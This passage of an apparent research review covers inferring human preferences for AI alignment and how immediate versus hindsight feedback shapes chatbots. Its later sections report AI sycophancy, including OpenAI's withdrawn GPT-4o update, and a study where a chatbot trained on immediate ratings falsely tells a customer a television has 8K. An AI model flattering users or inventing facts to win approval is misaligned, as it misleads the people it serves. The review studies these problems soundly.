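Evans and colleagues' system can distinguish tastes from errors only because they told it which errors to expect. Behaviour alone could not have taught it this, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a *planner*, *p*, applied to a *reward*, *R*. The reward is how much she wants each thing, and the planner is everything that turns those wants into action, including her biases. Together they produce her behaviour, *π*:

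*p*(*R*) = *π*.

An observer sees only *π*, which many different pairs could produce. Suppose Joe always takes the cake.

| What Joe wants | How he chooses | What would help him |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | Picks what he wants most | Offering him cake |
| To avoid cake | Picks what he wants least | Keeping cake away |
| Nothing | Takes cake out of pure habit | Nothing |
| To do exactly what he does at each moment | Picks what he wants most at that moment | Leaving him alone |
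| Fruit | Gives in to temptation | Keeping cake away |

The second row works for anybody. Let −*p* be the planner that responds to any reward as *p* would respond to the negative of that reward. Then −*p* applied to −*R* gives the same behaviour as *p* applied to *R*. In the formula for random slips, changing the sign of both *α* and *U* leaves the probabilities the same, so if Joe valued cake at −1 and had an *α* of −2, he would also take it 88% of the time.

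Watching Joe for longer would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and they show that any reward, paired with some planner, still fits that behaviour. An AI also has no course of action that is safe under every reward. Whatever it does, there is some reward for which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest shortfall possible for any course of action and any reward.

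When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often pick the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward.

1. A program that describes any pair can also produce the behaviour, with one short extra step that applies the planner to the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
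2. "Joe wants nothing and simply does *π*" takes hardly any more code than *π*. This empty explanation is therefore among the simplest.
3. Changing the sign of a planner and its reward also takes very little code, so any sensible explanation is about as simple as its opposite.
4. A sensible explanation also has to specify which of Joe's choices are mistakes and how bad they are, which probably makes it longer than the empty one.

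The fourth step is a conjecture supported by examples. In one study, people changed what they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of these people has to include the size of each effect. The other steps hold for any reasonable programming language, though nobody has a precise definition of "reasonable".

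### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that value learning needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that cannot be learned from observation. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being foolish.

The least controversial assumption is that *α* is positive, meaning that people are at least slightly more likely to choose what they want than what they don't. This rules out the second row of the table. Evans and colleagues also assume this, and that any systematic errors come from false beliefs or present bias. Their system would infer the wrong preferences for a walker with some other bias.

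Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend a more general assumption, resource rationality, which holds that people make sensible use of limited time and brainpower. Someone who buys the same lunch every day may be saving the effort of deciding. The assumption favours explanations in which a mistake saved effort, and it gives more weight to choices people made after long thought. It also counts against the hypothesis that Joe is anti-rational, since he would then spend as much effort finding the worst option as others spend finding the best. Armstrong and Mindermann are less hopeful because they think this kind of analysis is extremely difficult in practice and wrongly treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

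Another approach is to examine how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand, which her opponent, Bob, can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out that he is unlikely to have both tens. Or perhaps she is in love with Bob, wants him to win, and has concluded from his confident play that he does have them. To tell which motive she had, we would need to see whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner, and to know what the signals in her brain stand for.

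Finally, a system could ask people which of their choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that the answers vary with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

These assumptions rule out the absurd explanations fairly easily. They do much less to separate the first row of Joe's table, where he likes cake, from the last, where he wants fruit but gives in. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden disagreed with Hausman on this point, though all three would accept that *α* is positive. An engineer who has to choose an assumption therefore takes a side in that dispute, whether or not she knows it.

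### Extrapolating what humanity would want

Some proposals aim directly at the idealised preference. They are related to ideal-adviser theories, except that a machine has to work out the advice. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky (2004) introduces with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in there. The diamond is actually in box B, so although Fred has decided on A, his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for B.

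The AI starts with everything it knows about the world and each person, ideally including a complete record of the state of their brain. It then estimates what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. The third condition deals with wants that a person rejects. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred, under the pretext of protecting others. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky does not count the plan as part of Fred's volition if a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

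Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can be unreliable. *Spread* means that it could have several outcomes. *Muddle* means that the person's wishes contradict each other, as when he will complain whether or not he gets a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. He would agree to take box B as soon as he heard that it held the diamond, but he might find the wishes of a far more intelligent self incomprehensible.

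The AI acts only where many people's volitions agree strongly. It considers the strength of wishes as well as the number of people who hold them, so a firm, consistent wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. The AI also needs much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. He would not have the AI fill our lives with cheesecake on that basis, but he thinks it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should suspend itself or call a programmer.

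This caution partly answers Carlsmith's worry that equally good idealisations may disagree. Where they do, spread is high and the AI leaves the decision open. But Yudkowsky's definition does not determine which idealisations the AI should consider. He calls the extrapolating step "something complicated" and says that people's own wishes should govern how it works, which brings back the circularity described earlier. Someone must also decide whose volition to include, such as whether to count embryos, people with severe dementia or animals.

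Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that the proposal treats people as black boxes. If the AI concluded that humanity would want some surprising policy, nobody could trace that conclusion back to anything people care about. Yudkowsky holds human helpers to a stricter rule, under which a friend should not claim to act on Fred's behalf if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees. He thinks an extremely powerful AI needs different precautions, since carrying out a fatal wish just because Fred insists would not really help him.

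### A specified process of reflection

The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines the term as any attempt to specify an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Paul Christiano proposed a version that replaces Yudkowsky's "something complicated" with a definite procedure. It uses a detailed record of one person's brain to pick out a mathematical model of that person. The simulated person would be in a safe virtual setting, with enormous computing power and as much time as she likes. She could study, consult copies of herself, and eventually write down a formula that ranks possible futures. The AI's goal is to maximise whatever formula she would write.

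The AI has to predict the simulation's result without anyone running it, much as a mathematician may be confident about a sum that nobody has carried out. Some predictions are easy. For example, the person would almost certainly not write a formula that favours killing everyone. Finer questions, such as how to weigh liberty against comfort, might depend on details of her thinking that the AI could not foresee.

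Christiano (2012) claims only that the goal he defines in *A formalization of indirect normativity* was, as far as he knew, the first precisely specified one that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He does not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI. The brain record might pick out a model that behaves like the person for an hour but not after a century. She might also go mad, or talk herself into something monstrous, and the definition would still count her formula as correct. As with Carlsmith's thousand years of thought, specifying the process precisely doesn't make it the right one.

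Stuart Armstrong has suggested a much smaller step, which he calls *one-step hypotheticals*. The AI starts with a model of a person as she is now and a large set of short prompts, such as a question from a friend or an item on television. For each prompt, it estimates how she would judge the issue if this were the first such prompt she met within, say, a week. For example, most people have never considered whether a newly discovered tribe of surviving Neanderthals should have human rights, but they would have a reaction if asked.

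The limits on length and number keep the AI from reshaping the person while it claims to consult her. In the notation used earlier, the proposal changes *k* slightly so that *i* stays the same. But the answers are first reactions, so they are closer to momentary preferences than to reflective ones. Armstrong expects them to contradict each other more often than answers to familiar questions do, because wording and timing will matter more. A system that used them would need another rule to resolve the contradictions, which he treats as a separate problem.

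### Testing predictions and their acceptance

Researchers can check a prediction about what someone would think after an hour of reflection, though not after a thousand years. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* reports an early test in which one language model guided people through a reflective dialogue and another used the dialogue to predict how each person would judge new examples of an AI agent's behaviour. In studies with 30 participants, these predictions were 9–12% more accurate than those of a similar model without a reflective dialogue. This shows that the dialogue contains useful information about a person's judgements, but the studies did not test whether a model could predict where reflection would lead before the person had reflected.

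To test that, a researcher would record people's first answers, have the model predict their later ones, and keep the predictions hidden while people reflect. Overall accuracy could be misleading. Suppose 20 out of 100 people change their minds. A model that predicts no change for anyone is right 80% of the time. Another model names 15 people who will change, and is right about 10 of them. Its overall accuracy is 85%, but it misses half of the changes and is wrong about a third of the people it names. The researcher should also report how well the model does with people who change their minds, and ask a comparison group the same question twice without reflection in between.

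An accurate prediction of what people would want after reflection is of limited use if they reject the result. Marius Hobbhahn, Eric Landgrebe and Beth Barnes surveyed about 1,000 people in the United States in 2022. Many said their view of abortion would stay the same even if they changed their mind about whether a fetus is conscious. But respondents generally favoured letting society settle such questions through some form of reflection, such as a debate between well-intentioned experts or thinking for a long time. Approving of a procedure in general is easier than accepting a verdict against one's own view, so the second finding supports idealised preferences less than it first appears to.

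### Asking for values instead of choices

Klingefjord and colleagues ask people what they care about, so that the system has less to infer. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value as a criterion that someone uses in choosing and that matters to her for its own sake. Suppose she is picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend. It has to be open, and it should be a place where they can talk intimately, but only the wish for intimate talk expresses a value.

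They tried this with 500 people chosen to represent the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant considered how a chatbot should answer a difficult message, for example from a Christian girl who is thinking about having an abortion. A separate interviewer chatbot, built on GPT-4, asked participants what they would pay attention to. If someone answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the interviewer might ask what good thing the rule protects, or ask about a time when the participant had acted on the same concern. It then summarised the answers on a *values card*. One criterion from the interviews was whether the reply could help the girl see her life through the eyes of someone older. The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants.

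The researchers then asked which values people thought wiser. They counted one value as wiser than another if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second, perhaps because the first makes clear what was important about the second. GPT-4 wrote short stories about a person who moves from one value to another, and each participant read three and decided whether the person had become wiser. Where most agreed that the person had, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. Participants thought it wiser, for instance, to help a user put her own understanding into words than to give her a list of different viewpoints.

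To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages, which passes support along the arrows from each value to those judged wiser. If A is wiser than B and D is wiser than A, then A passes the support it gets from B on to D. With standard settings, B, A and D score in the ratio 1 : 1.85 : 2.57. This helps a value that few people know about to rank highly, provided that judgements of wisdom are transitive. This seems to have happened with "Informed Autonomy", the value most often expressed by people who had had or considered an abortion. As more participants' arrows came in, it climbed the PageRank list but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. Because this is one value in one scenario, it is an encouraging example more than a general result.

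About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair place on the graph. Three quarters said they had gained respect for other participants. People who began with a slogan felt as well represented as anyone else.

These answers are good evidence that people accept the process, but they do not show that the top values are wiser. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. An experimenter could check this as Nielsen and Rehbeck checked their axioms, by giving other participants an equally well-written story in which the person moves in the opposite direction. If they approve of that too, the arrow reflects the storytelling rather than greater wisdom. This check matters more now than in 2024 because today's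 models write far more persuasively than GPT-4.

Participants also judged wisdom quickly, and half finished everything within 15 minutes. They were judging a change in a fictional person's life. In this report's terms, their votes are momentary preferences about which values are more reflective. Someone who tried to live by the "wiser" value for a year might disagree.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) treats the moral graph as one example of a *thick model of value*, which represents why people want things as well as what they want. Such a model could record that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. The paper proposes using these models for companies, markets and governments as well as AI systems. It argues that a platform measures a user's wish for connection as "daily active users", that its investors measure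 it as quarterly revenue, and that each step loses some of what the user wanted.

Edelman and colleagues also raise the familiar objection that preferences cannot settle what the ideal conditions are. But their own approach also depends on outside decisions, because someone has to define what counts as a value and what makes one value an improvement on another, and those definitions will influence the results. They openly take a stance on these questions and argue that it leaves people free to hold many different values. They describe the approach as still mostly theoretical.

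### The case against preferences as the target

Both proposals grew out of a wider dissatisfaction with preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a preference is only a ranking of two options and does not contain the reasons for it, so a system that knows only the ranking will struggle to predict what the person would want in a new situation. They suggest modelling a decision in three steps: a person evaluates the options by several standards, such as price and comfort, weighs the standards against each other as far as she can, and acts.

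The second step may not produce a ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who can stay in a democracy, where she is at serious risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better without finding them equal. A system that gives each option a single score has to rank one above the other or treat them as equal. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) endorses this critique and adds that current methods treat preferences as fixed and the same for everyone.

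Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that people misdescribe what AI companies do. When raters compare two answers for RLHF, they usually judge which is more helpful or truthful by the company's instructions, and may have no personal wish for either, so the data reflect how well an assistant does its job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose making this the official aim, with the standards for an AI system's role negotiated by the people it affects. A good assistant would admit uncertainty about what a person wants, help her make an informed choice when the options are hard to compare, and let her values develop without manipulating them. If she wanted to hurt someone out of anger, it might try to dissuade her.

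They accept that a system can aim at informed preferences when someone's wants change only because she learns more, but they see no such solution when her values themselves change.

A defender of idealised preferences can accept that the emigrant's case counts against complete rankings, because idealised preferences need not be complete. Under the rule given earlier, if her choice varies between defensible idealisations, neither country is better for her and the system should leave the decision to her. Idealisation can also take reasons into account. If she values honesty because it builds trust, a system has some basis for predicting what she would say about a truth that could only destroy trust.

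The defender can also ask how people should agree on the standards for a good assistant. Those who negotiate them may be as misinformed or angry as anyone else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues seem to recognise this when they discuss whether copyright holders should be able to veto the copying of their work. One justification they offer is that everyone would, on reflection, prefer such a veto once they understood its costs and benefits. An assistant that tries to calm an angry user also relies on an estimate of what she would want later.

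This defence does not cover changes in values that come from something other than new facts or better reasoning. A woman deciding whether to join a religious order might come to endorse whichever life she chooses. If so, the assistant cannot use her idealised preferences to recommend either life, but it can still apply Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' standard. By that standard, it should help her find out what each life is like, perhaps by putting her in touch with people who joined and people who left, and let her choose.

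## Immediate and delayed feedback in AI systems

A woman who asks an assistant whether to join a religious order may not know for years whether the answer helped her. Because developers can't wait that long, much of the human feedback they train on consists of ratings people give within minutes of reading an answer. *Hindsight feedback*, a rating given after the rater has seen the real or simulated consequences, is much rarer. In the few studies that collected both kinds of rating from the same people, the later ratings were often lower.

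### How a quick rating becomes a training target

RLHF starts with people comparing two answers to the same request. Developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score *r*. In the usual formula, which Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, set out, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))).

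This is the rule for random slips from the previous section, with scores in place of people's values. If 73% of raters prefer A to B, A's score should be about 1 point higher than B's. The developers then adjust the assistant to produce answers with high scores, subtracting a penalty from the score if the assistant drifts too far from the model they started with.

A modest majority among raters can turn into a nearly fixed habit. If *β* is the strength of the penalty and training finds the best trade-off, it multiplies the odds of A against B by

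exp((*r*(A) − *r*(B)) / *β*).

Suppose the starting model gave the two answers equally often and *β* is 0.25. The odds of A over B become e⁴ to 1, or about 55 to 1, so the assistant now gives A 98% of the time, even though 27% of raters preferred B.

Someone who rates advice before acting on it can't tell how well it will serve her, so she can only go by what she expects to happen. Better advice raises her expectations, but they also rise if the same advice is given without mentioning its drawbacks. A reward model trained on her ratings has no way to distinguish the two cases.

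### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote, and on 28 April the company began withdrawing it. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* later gave a longer account. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed this had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) in check. It also acknowledged that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. Other changes in the update, involving memory and more recent data, had looked beneficial separately but may have made the sycophancy worse in combination.

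Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had gone well, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, however, thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results. It released the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because, like the new training signal, it measured whether people liked the answers at the time. OpenAI's account is less useful for judging how much the thumbs data contributed, because the company changed several things at once.

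### Rating a purchase after it arrives

Liang and colleagues changed only the feedback. In their main task, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products. The chatbot has a full list of their features, but the customer has to ask about them. Each customer has one essential requirement, and the result of the visit scores

- 0 if the customer buys nothing;
- −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement;
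- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

In one test, the customer needed a television with an 8K screen. Televisions A and C both had one, and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Television B cost $1,010, but the chatbot's list didn't give its resolution. If B was unsuitable, buying C would score 1 and buying A would score about 0.77 (1,438/1,860). A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer bought it.

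To explain such claims, Liang and colleagues define two values. Simplified to a single purchase, they are

- foresight value = Σ *b*(*s*) · *U*(*s*);
- hindsight value = Σ *P*(*s*) · *U*(*s*).

Here *s* is a possible state of the facts, such as the television having 8K, and *U*(*s*) is the score in that case. *b*(*s*) is the customer's belief after the conversation, whereas *P*(*s*) comes from a model of the world that does not depend on what the chatbot told her.

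Suppose none of the televisions has 8K. If the chatbot admits this, the customer buys nothing, and both values are 0. If it claims that the cheapest one has 8K and she buys it, 95% convinced, the foresight value is 0.95 · 1 + 0.05 · (−1) = 0.9, but the hindsight value is −1. The false claim therefore scores higher than the admission if she rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation, but lower if she rates it after delivery.

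Waiting for real deliveries would be slow, and bad advice could hurt real people. Liang and colleagues therefore use *hindsight simulation*. After the customer decides, a language model generates a plausible outcome, and the rater sees it before giving feedback. They argue that errors in the simulation do limited harm, because the chatbot cannot influence those errors through what it tells the customer. This removes the incentive to mislead her, but the simulation can still be inaccurate. If it wrongly made every expensive product turn out well, the chatbot would learn to recommend expensive products.

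The training feedback was also simulated. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, played the customers and judged which of two shops had served them better, in 10,000 comparisons for each task. As a check, 30 people judged each of ten pairs, and the model agreed with the majority on all ten. Ten pairs is a small sample, though the judgement is fairly simple when the customer has one clear requirement.

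With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the customers' actual results got worse. With hindsight feedback, both improved. These are the final results for Llama-2-7B, a smaller model that served as the chatbot:

| Feedback used in training | Average satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Average result for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, with outcomes simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
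| Hindsight, with outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

No result is worse than −1 and only an unsuitable purchase scores below 0, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable. They would have done better to buy nothing. The last row supports the argument about errors, since a weaker simulator made customers' results only slightly worse.

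Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of another small model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. Each participant got a product requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
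|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average result | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have no reason to prefer either chatbot. The study shows this clearly, but the task took only five minutes and no participant received a television. The participants also did not choose their own needs. Like Ron with his pneumonia, they had a fixed aim and lacked a fact, which is the easiest kind of case for a later rating to correct.

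Hindsight also corrects only what the rater gets to see. In most of the experiments, the simulated customers learned only about the product they had bought. One chatbot trained this way told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, although the $770 model had them too. The customer got a suitable machine and knew of no reason to complain, but the purchase scored about 0.81, the cheaper model's price divided by the price paid.

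Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a rater can miss by not waiting longer. If each step into the future counts for *γ* times as much as the one before, a rater who sees *N* steps ahead misses at most *γ*^(*N* + 1) of the largest possible difference between two chatbots. With a *γ* of 0.9, that limit is 90% for an immediate rating, 11% after 20 steps and 0.5% after 50. However, the proof assumes that the person's preferences stay the same. Someone who leaves school at sixteen may judge the decision differently at twenty and at forty, and adding steps would not show which judgement to use.

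### What users approve of in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, during a week in December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation leads someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really her own, or act in ways that don't fit her values. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models rate and summarise the conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

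Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate and severe cases together made up around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% for software development. In some of these cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief that intelligence agencies were watching her. In others, it called a user's partner "toxic", or wrote every message in a courtship and said when to send it. Users had generally asked for these responses and rarely objected to them.

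To find out whether users liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down.

| What the conversation contained | Approval compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds | Above |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above |
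| Signs that the user had acted on Claude's value judgement | Below |
| Signs that the user had acted on Claude's script or plan | Below |

The figures in the last two rows cannot show how often people approve of Claude's advice, such as a script, and then regret acting on it. Sharma and colleagues identified these cases partly by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me". People who write that are likely to click thumbs down, so some of the disapproval comes from how the researchers chose the cases. The sample may also miss users who were delighted after sending the message and users who regretted it a month later, because neither group would necessarily have left such a sign in the conversation.

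Most people also never click either button, and Anthropic notes that those who do probably had an unusually good or bad experience. Each click rates a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a less compliant reply. Someone in distress may also be grateful for any attentive answer, which would raise approval for reasons unrelated to losing her independence.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high approval may reveal a weakness of training on short-term preferences, but they also consider that people may have a robust desire to defer. They don't regard deference as bad in itself, and adults sometimes knowingly hand decisions to others. If a user would still be glad a year later that Claude wrote her messages, her momentary and reflective preferences agree, and it is hard to say the assistant failed her. The thumbs data can't distinguish her from a user who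 would later be appalled, because nobody asked users again after their first rating.

Asking again would not settle every case. The customer whose television lacks 8K finds out when she turns it on, but a person who believes that her neighbours are spying on her may never see anything she accepts as evidence against it. Most of the users who adopted false beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation, and they kept approving. A later rating from someone in this position might be just as high but would still rest on missing or false information.

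Thumbs data need not have this effect on an assistant, since developers also train on other material, including examples generated from written principles. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the replies that the reward model scored highest. This did not change the share of disempowering replies much, so the reward model neither reproduced users' apparent preference for such replies nor did much to reduce them.

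### Choosing between chatbots

Experiments avoid some of these problems because every participant gives an opinion, not just those who feel strongly enough to click. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to an agreeable chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, then pick the one they would most like to continue with. Regardless of the order in which they met the chatbots, 54.6% of participants chose the agreeable one, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random.

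People who chose the agreeable chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Many participants may therefore have been choosing company, and a pleasant manner is a good reason to choose a companion. Their votes should not be treated as a judgement about which chatbot's advice would serve them best.

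*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four chatbot personas. Participants gave the objective persona lower scores for respect than the standard version or either of two sycophantic ones. They changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of the discussions. Their confidence in their opinions rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no clear difference between the personas. A developer could respond to the low respect scores by dropping the objective persona or by making it more polite.

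Agreeable answers can also harm other people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when those actions involved deception or other harm. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants also became more convinced that they were right, and they still preferred the agreeable model. A user's immediate rating doesn't reflect a friend's hurt feelings, and her later rating may not either if she never learns of them.

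All these choices came at the end of a short conversation, before anyone had acted on it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) makes the choice more consequential by asking participants whether they want the same chatbot for a future conversation and applying the answer for a random 1% of them. This gives people a reason to answer honestly about what they want next, but their answer is still an in-the-moment preference.

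Longer use may also change what people want. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, most of them on assigned topics. The paper reports that emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen to receive it. If the researchers had asked participants on the last day whether they were happy with the chatbot, some of the approval might have come from preferences that the chatbot had helped to form.

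### Reliance that people do not notice or do not like

A rating can also mislead because people misjudge what influenced them. *First Impressions* (2026) gave participants AI summaries alongside reviews by other users. Participants ranked the summaries as less influential than the reviews, and mostly sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them first. Telling participants to be more sceptical of AI would not help much, because they were already sceptical. The paper suggests showing them afterwards which source had influenced them.

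Some people notice their reliance on AI and dislike it. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students said they had stopped checking an AI system's output. One felt "shame I have to rely on it rather than my own knowledge". Yet they did not cut back, and often turned to the AI for more help when they got stuck. The paper suggests that the shame and frustration left them with less reason to stop.

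These students resemble the phone users in *Digital Addiction* who wanted limits on their own use. In a usage log, they would look like satisfied customers because they come back every day. Still, their shame alone doesn't establish what they would think on reflection. After a few years of work, a student might decide that every programmer relies on such tools and that she had been too hard on herself, or she might wish she had learned to build a database. The interviews captured the students' disapproval at the time, and only interviewing them again later could show which view lasts.

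### Recommendation feeds

Feeds usually get even less direct feedback than chatbots, because most people never rate what they see. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, described earlier, a platform that observes only the length of a visit cannot distinguish more worthwhile content from more tempting content. The platform could tell them apart by asking some users the next day, when they are no longer tempted to keep scrolling, whether the visit was worth their time. Their answers would then reflect the preferences of the forward-looking self.

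Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested a related idea in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They built one recommender that predicted what each person actually wanted and another that predicted what the person would ideally want. In an experiment with 6,488 people, recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but the people who received them felt better off and thought they had spent their time better. They were also willing to pay more for the service and more likely to say they would use it again.

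This is encouraging for a company that worries about losing customers. But people may describe their ideals too strictly, just as they may plan too strictly. Someone who says she would ideally read about economics every evening might enjoy one evening of it and feel proud of herself. A trial of several months could show whether she keeps reading.

On social media, what people click on and what they say they want can differ sharply. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm chose for its users with the most recent posts from the accounts they followed. The algorithm favoured posts likely to get a reaction, and the posts it chose expressed more anger and more hostility towards political opponents. Users said these posts made them feel worse about the other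 side, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm had picked.

Milli and colleagues also worked out what a feed ranked by users' stated preferences would contain. It had less anger and hostility, but it might also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. Stated preferences are a second kind of momentary preference, collected through survey questions instead of clicks. An angry headline influences these answers somewhat less than it influences clicks, because people have to stop and think before answering. But the answers don't show whether people would want to see more opposing views after thinking about how they form their opinions.

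### Asking again later

The most direct way to get a reflective rating is to ask the same person again later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* tested a browser extension that does this. When someone talks to a chatbot about a subject such as travel or homework, the extension asks for a rating. It then checks for a later email, such as a booking confirmation, that is on the same subject and shares enough words with the conversation. When it finds one, it shows the user the earlier exchange and asks whether they would now rate it differently.

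Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, most of them about homework, and 71 received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first.

| Aspect of the answer | Ratings that changed | Higher the second time | Lower the second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 |

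People became more critical of the chatbot on every aspect, counting a higher harmfulness rating as more critical. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (*p* = 0.045), and this is weak evidence because there were five tests. If nothing had really changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With only eight participants, one or two people could also account for much of the pattern.

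The interviews make the numbers more believable. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, and one of them pointed out that it no longer existed. Another raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the subject. Both had learned something that helped them judge the answer's quality, which is the kind of change Sobel's defence of idealisation supports.

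Other revisions may have had less to do with the consequences of the advice. An email on the same subject does not prove that the user acted on the advice, and one participant said that the repeated questions had made her more aware of how readily chatbots agree with her. The study had no comparison group that answered the same questions again at a random time, so it is hard to know how much of the decline came from the results of the advice, how much from the reminder, and how much from high first ratings moving back towards the middle.

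### Prompting people to think first

Instead of waiting, an interface can prompt people to think more before it records their preferences. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* does this through a guided dialogue. In one of its studies, 21 people watched an agent gather apples on a small farm shared with three others, and each explained whether the agent was behaving respectfully. A language model then guessed which features of the behaviour had mattered to each person and proposed others they might have overlooked. Participants replied to both and could change their minds.

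Next, the system asked about the cases it found hardest. It measured its uncertainty as

1 − |*p* − *q*|,

where *p* is the probability it gave to "respectful" and *q* the probability it gave to "disrespectful". With *p* at 0.55 and *q* at 0.45, the uncertainty is 0.9. With 0.95 and 0.05, it is only 0.1, and asking would teach the system little. A second study followed the same procedure with nine people and a self-driving car that had to choose whom to endanger.

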